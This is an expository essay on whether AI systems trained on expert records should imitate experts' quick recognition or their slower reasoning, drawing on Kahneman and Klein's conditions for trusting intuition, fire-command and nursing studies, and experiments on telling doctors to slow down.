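# Should AI imitate expert intuition or expert deliberation in high-stakes decisions?

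## The question and the dilemma behind it

Experts in medicine, firefighting and law often make important decisions quickly by recognising the kind of situation they are in, and they cannot always say afterwards what they recognised. Developers now build AI systems that advise on such decisions or make them, and many learn from records of what experts did. Researchers disagree about whether these systems should imitate the expert's quick judgement, the expert's slower reasoning, or neither.

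Hospital nursing shows the difficulty. *When caring becomes an art*, a study of how nurses learn to read patients, describes a patient who had been lying in bed for perhaps two hours and wanted to get up to urinate. The patient answered when the nurse spoke to her, but the nurse felt at once that walking to the toilet was a bad idea and asked her to sit back down. The patient fainted as soon as she sat. The only explanation in the study is the nurse's remarks that the patient's eyes fluttered a good deal and that she did not seem "present in her eyes".

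That nurse had recently graduated and could name at least part of the cue, but senior nurses sometimes can't name any of it. The systematic review *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills* found eleven papers in which experienced nurses described using intuition to spot patients who were getting worse, sometimes while their vital signs were still normal and they did not meet the hospital's criteria for calling help. "You can look at your patient and you … just know," one nurse said. People retell the hunches that came true more often than the ones that came to nothing, so we can't tell from these accounts how often such nurses are right. But suppose some of them are right very often, and a hospital trains a machine on ten thousand of their decisions. The machine could learn to raise the alarm for the same patients or, if anyone can find out what steps the nurses go through, it could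 learn to go through them too.

### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists commonly divide thinking into a fast kind and a slow kind, a distinction that Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made widely known. A person uses fast thinking to recognize a friend's voice from a "hello" on the telephone. This takes no effort, and the person could not describe the features of the voice that made it recognizable. The same person uses slow thinking to fill in a tax return, which takes attention and proceeds in steps that the person can usually report.

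Skilled intuition is a fast judgement that comes from recognising a situation learned through experience, without awareness of the cues used. Other fast judgements, such as prejudices and lazy first guesses, involve no such skill but may feel just as certain. Psychologists therefore attach conditions to trusting intuition, mainly that the setting has stable cues and gives accurate feedback. Deliberation is slow, effortful, controlled thought that compares options, applies rules or checks a first impression. Intuition and deliberation often work together. In the psychologist Gary Klein's model of the recognition-primed decision, an expert quickly recognises a workable option, then tests it more slowly by imagining how it would play out.

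Machines can also show something like fast, intuitive thinking. The research organisation BIT (2025) describes a language model that was given a text that resembled an old riddle about a car accident, a son and a surgeon. The text contained no riddle, but the model answered as though it did. According to BIT, the model applied a heuristic that fitted the problem's form without fully checking its content. A person skimming the text could easily make the same mistake. So being a machine does not guarantee deliberation, and an engineer can choose to copy either an expert's intuition or an expert's deliberation.

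### Copying verdicts and copying reasoning

An engineer who copies verdicts trains a system to reproduce what experts decide, by whatever process. The simplest method is behaviour cloning. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the objective as choosing the model's parameters to maximise log π(y | x), where x is the input, y is what the human did, and π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to that action. For the nurse, x would be everything the hospital recorded about the patient and y would be "call the doctor" or "do not". The formula doesn't include how the nurse got from x to y, so two models that assign the same probabilities get the same score, even if one relies on blood pressure and the other on which ward the patient is in.

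Copying reasoning, which is rarer, means building or training a system to follow the steps or rules that experts use or say they use. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* that current AI models of human decision-making are typically not built to replicate the cognitive process. They note that modellers of moral decisions tend to choose either a simple model, such as a linear formula, which fits human decisions in only some contexts, or a model such as a neural network, whose workings nobody can check against a person's.

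A model can agree with an expert in most cases while using a different decision process, then disagree in a case where a life depends on the choice. Suppose a doctor who allocates kidneys follows a rule. If one patient has waited more than five years and the other has not, the doctor chooses the one who has waited longer; otherwise, the doctor chooses the one with more years of life to gain. A linear model that awards points for each year of waiting and each year of life gained could match this doctor on most pairs of patients. Now compare a patient who has waited 5.1 years with one who has waited 4.9 years and stands to gain fifteen more years of life than the first. The doctor's rule gives the kidney to the first patient, while the linear model, on any ordinary weighting, gives it to the second.

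Much of the trouble comes from defining copying reasoning as copying either the rules experts use or the rules they say they use. These may differ, and an engineer who interviews experts learns only the stated rules.

### Cognitively aligned AI

Some researchers think that matching verdicts is not enough when the stakes are high. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call for cognitively aligned AI, meaning AI that reasons similarly to its users and faithfully communicates that reasoning. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches the process that produced the decision. A system that thinks like its user but makes up its explanations fails their test, as does one that truthfully reports a process its user finds foreign. They argue that some people and institutions may refuse to let any other kind of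 AI act for them, not that cognitive alignment is always best when stakes are high. They offer a survey of 150 Americans as preliminary support.

But which of the user's ways of reasoning should the AI share? Keswani and colleagues say that many people prefer AI that reasons as they would "given sufficient time and information". For a physician choosing which dying patient gets a kidney, they imagine an AI that decides as the physician would "whilst calm and rested". They suggest that cognitive alignment may work best if it focuses on "conscious, feature-level reasoning". They also discuss a hiring manager who claims to value educational diversity but favours graduates of elite universities. They propose showing the manager the conflict and asking how to resolve it, because the system "must reflect reasoning they endorse, not just patterns they exhibit".

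All of this already leans towards deliberation, and the motive is good, since a machine should not preserve a doctor's bias at the end of a double shift. But the nurse at the bedside showed skill in the quick judgement. An extra hour and a fuller chart might have improved the decision, or might have left it unchanged and only added an explanation after the fact. Keswani and colleagues do not say which process a system should follow when an expert's fast judgement is better than the same expert's considered one.

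Cleotilde Gonzalez and Hoda Heidari (2025), in *A Cognitive Approach to Human–AI Complementarity in Dynamic Decision-Making*, also want AI that thinks in human ways, but for a different purpose. They want people and machines to make better decisions together than either would alone, in situations that keep changing. According to a critical reply, *Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation*, they define cognitive AI as systems that emulate human cognitive processes. That matches the first of the two requirements in Keswani and colleagues' definition but omits the second, truthful reporting.

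Researchers also differ on which kind of cognition AI should emulate. *Cognitive AI*, by Cai, Gonzalez and colleagues, describes work at their institute that builds on instance-based learning, a theory in which people choose by recalling cases similar to the present one. Their models include memory decay and uneven attention. This process is much closer to recognition than to consciously weighing factors. Two groups that both want AI to reason like people could copy quite different parts of the same nurse's thinking.

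Gonzalez told Bittel (2026), in *The Next Generation of AI Won't Replace Humans*, that such models at first predict a person's choices little better than chance, but in some controlled tasks have reached up to 95 percent accuracy after a few dozen decisions. This impressive figure measures how often the model's verdicts match the person's. As the kidney example shows, a model can predict nearly every choice while reasoning differently, so the claim that it reasons as the person does needs separate evidence.

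Others would copy neither process. The reply to Gonzalez and Heidari argues that if noise and bias are basic features of human thought, a useful partner should compensate for them, and that designs should be judged by how well the team performs. Korteling and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, similarly favour machines that fill the gaps in human thinking. Amin, Yin and Khanna argue that an AI built to complement experts often does worse where the experts are strong, and the experts may then stop listening just when they need its advice. They also argue that an AI aligned with the experts wins their trust but may reinforce their mistakes.

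### The dilemma in four premises

The difficulty for anyone who does want to copy experts can be set out as an argument:

1. A machine trusted with high-stakes decisions should decide as well as the best experts and be able to say why.
2. In many fields the best experts decide largely by recognition.
3. Recognition does not disclose its cues.
4. The reasons that experts give are often reconstructed: experts put them together afterwards, and they may differ from the process that produced the decision.

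An engineer could train a machine to copy the experts' verdicts. If the training goes well, the machine gains their skill, but it has no account of why it decides as it does, because the experts never supplied the cues they relied on. The engineer could instead program the machine with the rules the experts say they follow. It could then report its own steps accurately, because it does follow those rules. But the rules may never have produced the experts' good decisions, so the machine may decide worse than they do. A third design trains one system on both the verdicts and the explanations. That system may decide well and give fluent explanations that have no connection to its decisions.

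Each premise could turn out to be false, and different kinds of evidence would count against each.

The demand that a machine "be able to say why" is partly a value judgement, so no experiment can refute it outright. It would be much weaker if a long record of good outcomes justified trust by itself, and if explanations did not help people catch errors, contest decisions or assign responsibility. Korteling and colleagues say that trust in AI should rest primarily on "its objective performance". Keswani and colleagues quote that sentence as a challenge to their own position, and allow that a dramatic advantage in accuracy could be reason enough to prefer one system over another. The demand to "decide as well as the best experts" may also be too low, because copying experts could hold back a machine that can do better than any of them.

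The claim about recognition would fail if close study of top performers showed that they reach their good decisions by comparing options or applying rules, and that their first impressions are no better than a novice's. Some expert work does fit that description. In *Understanding the processes involved in sepsis recognition across clinical contexts*, some nurses described identifying sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, by matching the patient to a protocol. One of them recalled the rule as any two of three signs: a breathing rate over 22, a systolic blood pressure below 100, or a newly altered conscious state. Such a rule is already explicit, so a programmer can quickly copy it. The dilemma applies only to decisions where experts outperform the protocol, and the word "largely" in the second premise must cover the mixed cases, including Klein's, in which a deliberate check follows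 the recognition.

Cues would count as disclosed if experts could list them and a beginner or a program using the list then did as well as the experts. A fire officer writing in Fire Engineering's *Brain and Fire* seems to meet the first condition. After crews had put out a blaze at the front of a supermarket, smoke kept flowing from the building as before. The officer concluded that a second fire was burning inside and sent in another team, who found it in a kitchen. "I could explain perfectly what I saw," the officer writes. Perhaps the officer reached this conclusion mostly by inference rather than recognition, in which case the example doesn't challenge the premise.

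Neonatal nursing is a harder test. Miletello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, studied how nurses in intensive care units for newborns detect NEC (necrotising enterocolitis), a dangerous bowel disease. Expert nurses know that any of several small changes may be the beginning of it, but all of these signs are likely to appear at some point in an infant's stay anyway. Experienced nurses have learned which clusters of signs matter and how they develop over time, and the teaching literature of the day gave beginners little help with that. An expert might therefore name every cue and still fail to pass on the skill.

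An expert who says "I just know" supports the third premise but is irrelevant to the fourth, which concerns experts who do give reasons. Those reasons would be accurate if they predicted the expert's decisions in new cases. Keswani and colleagues suggest changing the feature that someone claims to rely on and checking whether the choice changes as the explanation implies. They also cite research that finds self-reports, though flawed, more accurate than many other ways of learning what people think. However, in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) note that people readily produce explanatory stories and frequently overestimate how well they understand the matter. Much depends on how often experts misreport their reasons, since an engineer can tolerate it in one case in fifty.

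Even if all four premises are true, the argument still assumes that a machine's reasons have to come from the expert, and they might not. A system that copies verdicts could be simple enough for people to inspect, and people could then see the reasons for its verdicts, whatever the nurse's reasons were. Engineers could also train it on whether the patient got worse instead of on the nurse's opinion. And a reason that an expert constructs after the event can still be a good reason for the decision. A hospital that wants to know whether calling the doctor was justified may care less about what the nurse noticed first.

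## Expert intuition and when it can be trusted

AI should imitate experts' quick judgements only if those judgements are good, and psychologists have long disagreed about how good they are. Researchers who studied chess masters and fire commanders were impressed by their intuition, while those who studied clinical psychologists found that simple formulas usually predicted better. In 2009 a leading member of each group, Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, published a joint paper on when to trust a professional's intuition. AI developers still cite their answer, sometimes for fields where both seriously doubted experts' intuition.

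### Intuition as recognition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) accept a definition by Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who studied chess players: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue brings back something stored in the expert's memory, and that memory contains the answer. Kahneman and Klein like this definition because it removes the mystery from intuition. A nurse who feels that an infant is gravely ill is doing the same kind of thing as a small child who recognizes a dog by its real features but could not list them.

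Research on chess led Simon to this view. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly picked out the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered the best move. William Chase and Simon later estimated that a chess master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn. Masters think of a good move because the position resembles familiar ones, so they don't have to calculate every possible continuation.

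If skill is mostly recognition, it should fail when the familiar cues disappear. *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise* (Green, Rao and Rothschild, 2016) tested this by giving experts a task with the same logical structure as one they were good at, but in a different context. Their performance fell sharply. The experts had apparently learned what to do when they saw certain cues, but much less about why it worked. A machine that copied them perfectly would probably have the same weakness.

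### How fire commanders decide

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) found that experienced fire commanders rarely compared options in difficult incidents, and generally didn't feel that they were making decisions at all. The researchers had expected commanders to compare just two options, because there was no time to compare many. They interviewed 26 officers, who had 23 years of experience on average, and identified 156 points at which an officer could have done something else. At 127 of them, the officer had recognised a familiar kind of situation and done what that kind of situation calls for. Officers had compared options at only 18, and eight of those came from a single fire at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had fought before.

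One of the rescues shows how this works. A woman had jumped off a highway overpass and was dangling, semi-conscious and face down, on the metal supports of a sign while two firefighters held her arms and legs. To secure her, the commander first imagined using the standard tool, a Kingsley harness. It straps on from the front, so the crew would have to turn her over, which was dangerous for everyone. Attaching it from behind would badly strain her back. The commander rejected the harness and thought of the next standard tool, a Howd strap, but it had the same problem. Other ways of using the strap seemed too complicated to talk the crew through. Then the commander remembered the belts that firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders. A ladder belt goes on easily from behind and has only one buckle, so the commander called for one. All of this took less than a minute, and the commander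 never weighed two options against each other.

Klein and colleagues called this a recognition-primed decision. If the situation matches a familiar type well, the expert acts on the first response that comes to mind. If the match is doubtful, the expert imagines carrying out the response, then goes ahead, changes it, or drops it and considers the next one.

Kahneman and Klein classify imagining the response as a form of deliberation. An automatic process suggests the harness, and slow, effortful thought shows that it won't work. Klein is intuition's best-known defender, but when McKinsey Quarterly asked the two men when executives could trust their guts, he replied that nobody should act on a gut feeling without consciously evaluating it first. Kahneman was a little more permissive on this point, since a person under time pressure may have no choice.

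But experts often skip the imagined test, as the commanders did whenever the match was good. *Understanding pre-hospital blood transfusion decision-making for injured patients* cites a study of anaesthetists managing difficult airways, in which 91 percent of decisions were recognition-primed, and notes that anaesthetists usually carried out the first action they considered. So experts also need to recognise when something doesn't fit. One firefighter in Klein's study led a crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. The firefighter had no idea what was going on but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The firefighter credited a "sixth sense", while the researchers inferred that the heat, quiet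 and ineffective water together matched no familiar pattern.

Engineers can build a system that recognises situations but doesn't test its answers. In *Bongard*, Ding, Jin and Ji (2026) describe a model trained for "machine intuition", which reads a description of a situation and returns a probability for each possible answer without writing out any reasoning. They point out that chess models can already play at grandmaster level without searching ahead. But on the overpass, acting on the first option that came to mind would have endangered the woman and the crew.

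The rescue also shows two limits of the imagined test. People can check only for problems they think to imagine, and can test only the options that come to mind. Manufacturers make ladder belts for sturdy firefighters in thick coats, and the woman was slender and limp. She slipped through the belt and fell, but luckily another crew on a ladder below caught her. Tying a rope to her wrists would have been simpler and safer, but the commander didn't think of it until afterwards.

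Klein and colleagues studied how officers made decisions, not whether the decisions were correct. They relied on the officers' memories, in some cases of fires more than five years old, and did not formally check whether two people coding the same interview would agree. But the interviewers looked for comparisons and rules first and accepted other descriptions only when they found none, which makes the rarity of comparisons more convincing. The study is good evidence that experienced commanders seldom compare options, but little evidence that they would do worse if they did.

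### The case against trusting experts

The tradition of scepticism about expert intuition goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The forecasts covered outcomes such as students' grades and whether offenders would reoffend. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Later research, including statistical models of individual clinicians and a review of 136 comparisons, mostly supported this finding.

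Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955 while serving in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He watched them in field tests, interviewed them, and felt strongly that he knew how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as certain about the next candidate. Kahneman called this the illusion of validity. He and Amos Tversky later asked expert statisticians and methodologists, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would use in various studies. The experts answered intuitively and got it wrong, even though they knew the rules for calculating the answer.

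One group of researchers found expert judgment impressive and the other found it poor, largely because they studied different kinds of experts. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, observed that decision researchers had looked mainly at experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had looked mainly at experts in static subjects, such as physicists. Shanteau thought this explained why the two literatures disagreed.

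The sceptics also tended to run controlled experiments, while Klein's colleagues did fieldwork at fire stations and on ships. Kahneman and Klein doubt that this difference matters much in itself, since researchers have found the same biases in courtrooms and property deals, and have tested the recognition-primed model in the laboratory.

The standards of performance probably matter more. Klein's side usually identifies experts by asking their colleagues. If firefighters say a fire would have spread less under a different captain, that captain counts as an expert. The sceptics compare the professional with a formula that makes the best possible use of the same information, which is much harder to beat. A clinician can outperform every novice and still do worse than the formula, so two researchers could correctly report impressive skill under one standard and failure under the other.

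Asking colleagues who the best experts are is also risky. *Expert Status and Performance* found that people's ratings of their own expertise closely tracked their peers' ratings of them (a correlation of 0.85), but that these ratings were a poor guide to who answered questions accurately. An engineer who asks around the ward for the best nurses to copy may end up copying the most respected ones instead.

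### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein expected to argue and found that they mostly agreed. If intuition is recognition, they reasoned, then there must be something to recognise, and the expert must have had a chance to learn it. That gives two conditions for skilled intuition:

1. The environment must have high validity, meaning that there are stable relationships between cues that people can observe and what happens next, or between cues and the results of possible actions.
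2. The person must have had adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

Kahneman and Klein place firefighting and medicine in environments of "fairly high validity" because a burning building very probably gives some sign before it collapses, and an infant probably shows some sign of infection before the obvious symptoms. A high-validity environment can still be very uncertain. Poker players lose many hands they played well, but good play reliably improves their chances, and they can learn what good play is.

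Stock picking is at the other extreme. If traders could predict from public information that a share would rise, they would already have bought it and driven up its price. Kahneman and Klein say much the same of long-term political forecasting, mostly because of a study that the political scientist Philip Tetlock ran for almost 20 years. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock had experts divide ten points among three possible outcomes of an event according to how likely each was. The outcomes might be that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. On long-term questions, the experts did no better than untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible, so no amount of experience could have helped.

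Some environments are worse than uninformative because their feedback teaches people the wrong intuitions. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called these environments wicked. His example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that certain patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing between patients, and the hunches kept coming true because these checks gave the patients typhoid.

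This example should worry anyone who plans to copy experts. If a hospital had trained a machine on that physician's predictions and then checked them against what happened to the patients, the predictions would have looked excellent. But the machine would have learned to pick out the patients whom the physician was about to infect, and it would have stopped being accurate once the physician began washing hands between patients.

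Some writers use "wicked" more loosely. *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025), which applies Hogarth's idea to AI agents, uses the word for any environment with changing rules, novelty, or sparse or ambiguous feedback. Its example is a shopping chatbot whose customer leaves abruptly after seeing some recommendations. The customer might be dissatisfied, distracted or undecided, and the abrupt exit doesn't show which. This feedback is poor, but unlike the physician's typhoid cases, it doesn't encourage one particular wrong belief.

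People still have intuitions when neither condition holds. Kahneman and Klein describe a student, Julie, who could read fluently at age four and is about to graduate from university. Most people asked to guess her average grade immediately think of one about as impressive as reading at four. Early reading is only weakly related to university grades, so the guess should be much closer to the average student's grade. People have answered an easier question, how impressive her early reading is, and used the answer for the harder one.

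A guess of this kind feels the same as a skilled judgement. Confidence depends largely on whether the available information forms a coherent story, and flimsy, repetitive evidence often does. Kahneman and Klein therefore regard confidence as an unreliable guide to accuracy. They advise judging an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning in it. So an engineer can't filter the guesses out of a set of expert judgements by keeping only the ones the experts felt sure of.

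### Which professions meet the conditions

Shanteau reviewed the evidence on a range of occupations and sorted them by how well experienced people performed. Kahneman and Klein reproduce the lists:

| Experienced professionals did well | Experienced professionals did poorly | On both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists | Nurses |
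| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | Stockbrokers | Physicians |
| Chess masters, test pilots, photo interpreters | Court judges, intelligence analysts | Auditors |
| Accountants, insurance analysts | College admissions officers, personnel selectors | |

The two conditions explain most of this pattern. A chess master finds out within hours whether a plan worked. A college admissions officer waits years to learn how the admitted students did, and never learns how the rejected ones would have done. Shanteau also thought that experts do better when what they judge doesn't change much, as with soil and grain. That can't be essential, since test pilots are among the experts who do well, and firefighters can judge fires well even though a fire changes from minute to minute.

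A profession's prestige doesn't predict which list it is on. Grain inspectors did well, while psychiatrists and court judges did poorly. This result counts against the argument that AI should learn from judges because they are experienced and trusted with grave decisions.

The third column may be the most important, because it contains the medical professions. Professionals in this column are skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. They believe this is the norm. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at judging signs of fraud. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. A financial analyst may be able to tell whether a company will sell its products but have no idea whether its shares are underpriced.

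Professionals often can't tell where their own skill ends. Kahneman thinks that good feedback on short-term tasks makes them confident, and that they carry this confidence over to long-term tasks where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. In Klein's experience, engineers and weather forecasters typically refuse to give opinions outside their area, perhaps because their mistakes are obvious and have direct consequences for them. Either way, a developer who wants an AI to imitate physicians would have to work out which of their judgements are good.

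### Problems in applying the conditions

The theory can easily become circular if we infer that an environment has low validity because experts perform badly in it, and then use the low validity to explain their poor performance. Kahneman and Klein admit that validity is "not always easy" to determine, and that nobody knew in advance how Tetlock's study would come out. They do offer some arguments that don't rely on expert performance, such as the one about share prices. They also ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and whether anyone could have predicted it.

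A better check is whether a statistical formula can predict the outcome from recorded cues. If it can, valid cues exist, regardless of how well experts perform. A formula's failure doesn't rule out valid cues, though, because they may not have been recorded. Hospital charts, for example, don't usually note how a patient's eyes look.

Kahneman and Klein say that talented people will eventually develop skill if their environment provides valid cues and good feedback. Baseball scouts are a hard case for this theory. By Kahneman and Klein's account, scouts had ample opportunity to learn, and some variables did predict how good a player would be, but scouts often neglected those variables and were swayed by such things as the player's appearance. The scouts' feedback may plausibly have been too slow, or too muddled by everything else that affects a player's career. But if we can always say afterwards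 that the feedback wasn't good enough, no failure by experts could count against the theory.

The conditions also don't specify how valid an environment must be to count as "sufficiently" valid, or how much practice is "adequate." Kahneman and Klein differed when McKinsey Quarterly asked them about major strategic decisions such as mergers and entering new markets, and neither cited a measurement that could settle the disagreement. Klein said that these were not high-validity environments but had enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman said that he would be wary of intuition about any problem that was unique or nearly so, and that he worried about overconfidence.

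Kahneman and Klein's conditions leave so much room for interpretation that people can reach the answer they would like. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe a method for turning experts' judgement into automated systems that grade AI models. Citing Kahneman and Klein, they write that intelligence analysis, legal reasoning and financial risk assessment are "arguably" domains where important tasks may meet the conditions. Yet intelligence analysts and court judges are on Shanteau's list of poor performers. Goldfarb and colleagues could still be right, because they are talking about tasks, and expertise is fractionated. An analyst might be very good at judging whether a source is reliable and very bad at predicting coups. But they would need to show, for each task, that the experts' judgements are correct and not just that the experts agree.

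Tetlock's later work found that "superforecasters", who use structured methods and regularly check their calibration, clearly outperform experts who work without such methods. This makes it hard to maintain that world events are simply unpredictable. It doesn't quite contradict Tetlock's earlier result, because the later tournaments mostly asked about the coming months rather than the distant future. Superforecasters also deliberate a good deal, so their success is a poor argument for copying gut feelings.

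Reviews published since 2009 have largely kept the two conditions. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that expertise must repeatedly produce superior performance, which makes the conditions easier to apply. A developer can test for this directly by giving experts and novices the same cases with known outcomes and comparing their performance. If the experts don't do better, there is no skilled intuition to copy, even if the environment looks orderly.

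Expert judgments can't always be checked against outcomes. *Context Matters in Expert Performance* notes that a diagnosis can be difficult to confirm when there is no definitive test for the disease. It describes an alternative from David Weiss and Shanteau, who assess whether an expert treats similar problems alike and different problems differently. This helps identify erratic experts, but it can miss consistent bias. For example, a loan officer who turned down everyone from one side of town would score well.

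### Where intuition is worth copying

Copying an expert's intuition makes sense only for judgements that meet both conditions. For other judgements, the AI would learn a mixture of chance and prejudice, and its answers might well sound very confident. Kahneman and Klein think formulas should replace human judgement in many low-validity tasks, such as deciding who gets a personal loan, because formulas can detect weak cues and use them consistently. They think machines also do better when validity is extremely high, as with automatic trains in airports, because people's attention lapses. Expert intuition is most valuable between these extremes, where the cues are good but complicated.

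When nobody has recorded how cases turned out, the experts probably didn't find out either, and so had little chance to become skilled. Yet that is when developers are most tempted to copy experts' verdicts, because the verdicts can stand in for the missing right answers. The promising exceptions are jobs in which experts see results that nobody records. A nurse who asks a patient to sit back down and then sees the patient faint, for example, gets feedback within seconds.

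The nurse's feedback isn't perfect. Suppose she calls a doctor about a patient who looks wrong to her, the doctor starts treatment, and the patient stays well. The treatment may have worked, or the alarm may have been false, and she can't tell which. A nurse who calls too often could believe for years that her false alarms are saving lives.

Some high-stakes decisions do not meet the conditions for trusting intuition at all, such as choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney. Experience can teach a physician to predict how long each patient would live with the new kidney, because later check-ups and deaths provide feedback on such predictions. But whether five extra years for one patient should outweigh the other's longer wait is a question of fairness, and no later event will show the physician that the answer was wrong.

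## What deliberation adds to an expert's judgement

Extra time to think improves expert judgement in some tasks but not in others. Teachers of emergency medicine often advise trainees to stop and think when a first impression may be wrong, and some researchers want AI to reason as a physician would with enough time. But when experimenters told doctors to slow down, the doctors mostly took longer and made about as many mistakes. Chess players do find better moves when they have more time. One likely reason is that deliberation covers several activities, and extra time helps with only some of them.

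### The jobs of deliberation

*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient with obesity and poorly controlled diabetes whose left leg is painful, warm and red. This fits the familiar pattern of cellulitis, a skin infection. But a careful history might reveal recent surgery, immobility and a prescription for oral contraceptives, which together suggest a blood clot. Deliberation here means checking an answer that recognition has already supplied, as the imagined test does in Klein's model.

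Deliberation can also produce an answer when recognition doesn't. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, gives the example of multiplying 220 by 30. Most people don't know the product on sight, but they can multiply 22 by 3 and add two zeros to get 6,600. They are applying a rule, and rules can also replace expert judgement, as when a nurse counts a patient's signs against a sepsis protocol. In a truly novel case there may be no rule, and the expert may have to compare options, as Klein's officers did at the oil pumping station.

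People also deliberate to justify what they already think. De Neys points out that a person can work hard to find an argument for an intuition, even a mistaken one. A physician who has settled on cellulitis could spend five minutes assembling reasons for it and never look at the list of medicines. To an observer this would look much like checking the diagnosis, since it takes time and produces reasons. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* treats justification as one of deliberation's four functions, along with response control, response generation, and regulation. An engineer who trains a machine on experts' considered decisions would get a mixture of these functions, and might not be able to tell from the records which one the deliberation served in each case.

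### Whether intuition and deliberation are distinct

Psychologists disagree about whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree, as De Neys (2021) explains in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*. De Neys (2023) sets that dispute aside and argues against the common assumption that some answers can be reached only by deliberation.

In one famous puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The traditional account is that people who get this right also think of 10 cents first and then correct themselves. Researchers tested this by asking for two answers. Participants first had to answer immediately while facing a deadline, holding something else in memory, or both. Then they saw the puzzle again and could think for as long as they liked. Most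 of those whose final answer was right had also answered correctly the first time.

Deliberation still helped some people. De Neys cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which preventing deliberation lowered accuracy on a range of such puzzles from 62 to 52 percent. But people still gave most of the correct answers without it. De Neys suggests that adults have practised the relevant principles, such as comparing ratios, so often at school and in daily life that the slow steps have become automatic. If the same is true of experts, a physician's quick judgement draws on a good deal of reasoning that was once slow and deliberate.

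De Neys also asks how anyone knows when to start deliberating. If only slow thought could reveal that a first impression was wrong, people would have to deliberate to find out whether they needed to. De Neys's solution is that fast thinking produces several competing intuitions, and that a close contest between them sets off deliberation. In the simplest version, uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|,

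where I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions, each between 0 and 1. Suppose that the physician's intuition of cellulitis has a strength of 0.9 and the intuition of a clot has a strength of 0.2. Then U is 0.3, and the physician may treat the infection without further thought. If news of the surgery raises the clot to 0.7, U rises to 0.8. Once U passes some threshold, the physician starts to deliberate, which strengthens or weakens the intuitions, and stops when U falls below the threshold again.

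De Neys's theory is a sketch, and he doesn't say where the threshold lies. But if it is right, experts may not deliberate when they need to. A physician with one strong, mistaken intuition and no competing one would feel little uncertainty, and so would not check it.

Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions*, tested more directly whether the two modes need separate explanations. They asked 128 people to make 60 choices each between two stocks, using predictions from four imaginary experts whose past accuracy was shown on screen. They randomly assigned participants to two groups, telling one to decide spontaneously and as quickly as possible and the other to take their time and reflect. If deliberation is a distinct process, the second group should have relied more on step-by-step rules, such as following the most accurate expert who favours one stock over the other.

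In an experiment on choosing stocks, deliberation improved decisions slightly, apparently without changing the basic process. The deliberating group took 9.2 seconds per choice, compared with 5.6 for the other group, and picked the statistically better stock 91 percent of the time, compared with 87. In both groups, the model that fitted most people best was a network in which all the evidence acts at once, and options and evidence strengthen or weaken each other until one option wins.

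Stock-picking on a screen is a narrow test, though. Participants had every relevant fact in front of them, so they had no reason to search their memories or ask a question, and nine seconds is a short time to deliberate. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, go further than De Neys and see little justification for distinguishing intuition from deliberation. But even if they are right about the underlying process, reading the list of medicines still gives a physician information she would otherwise lack, so intuition and deliberation still serve different purposes. It becomes doubtful, however, that deliberation is a separate and better way of reasoning that an engineer could copy without the expert's intuition.

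### Telling doctors to slow down

In *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (2014), Norman, Sherbino and colleagues gave 20 cases to residents (doctors in specialist training) at three Canadian medical schools. In 2010 they told 96 residents to be as quick as possible without making mistakes. In 2011 they told 108 others to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group spent 89 seconds on each case, compared with 69 for the quick group, but their scores were nearly the same, at 45.0 and 44.5 percent. The residents were not randomly assigned, since the groups came from different years, so a difference in ability between the groups could have hidden a small effect.

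*Disrupting diagnostic reasoning* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2015) removed that weakness by randomly assigning 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians to fast or slow instructions. The slow group took 73 seconds per case and the fast group 55. The instructions again made no difference to accuracy, but experience made a large one. The emergency physicians were right 71 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the residents, and were also quicker.

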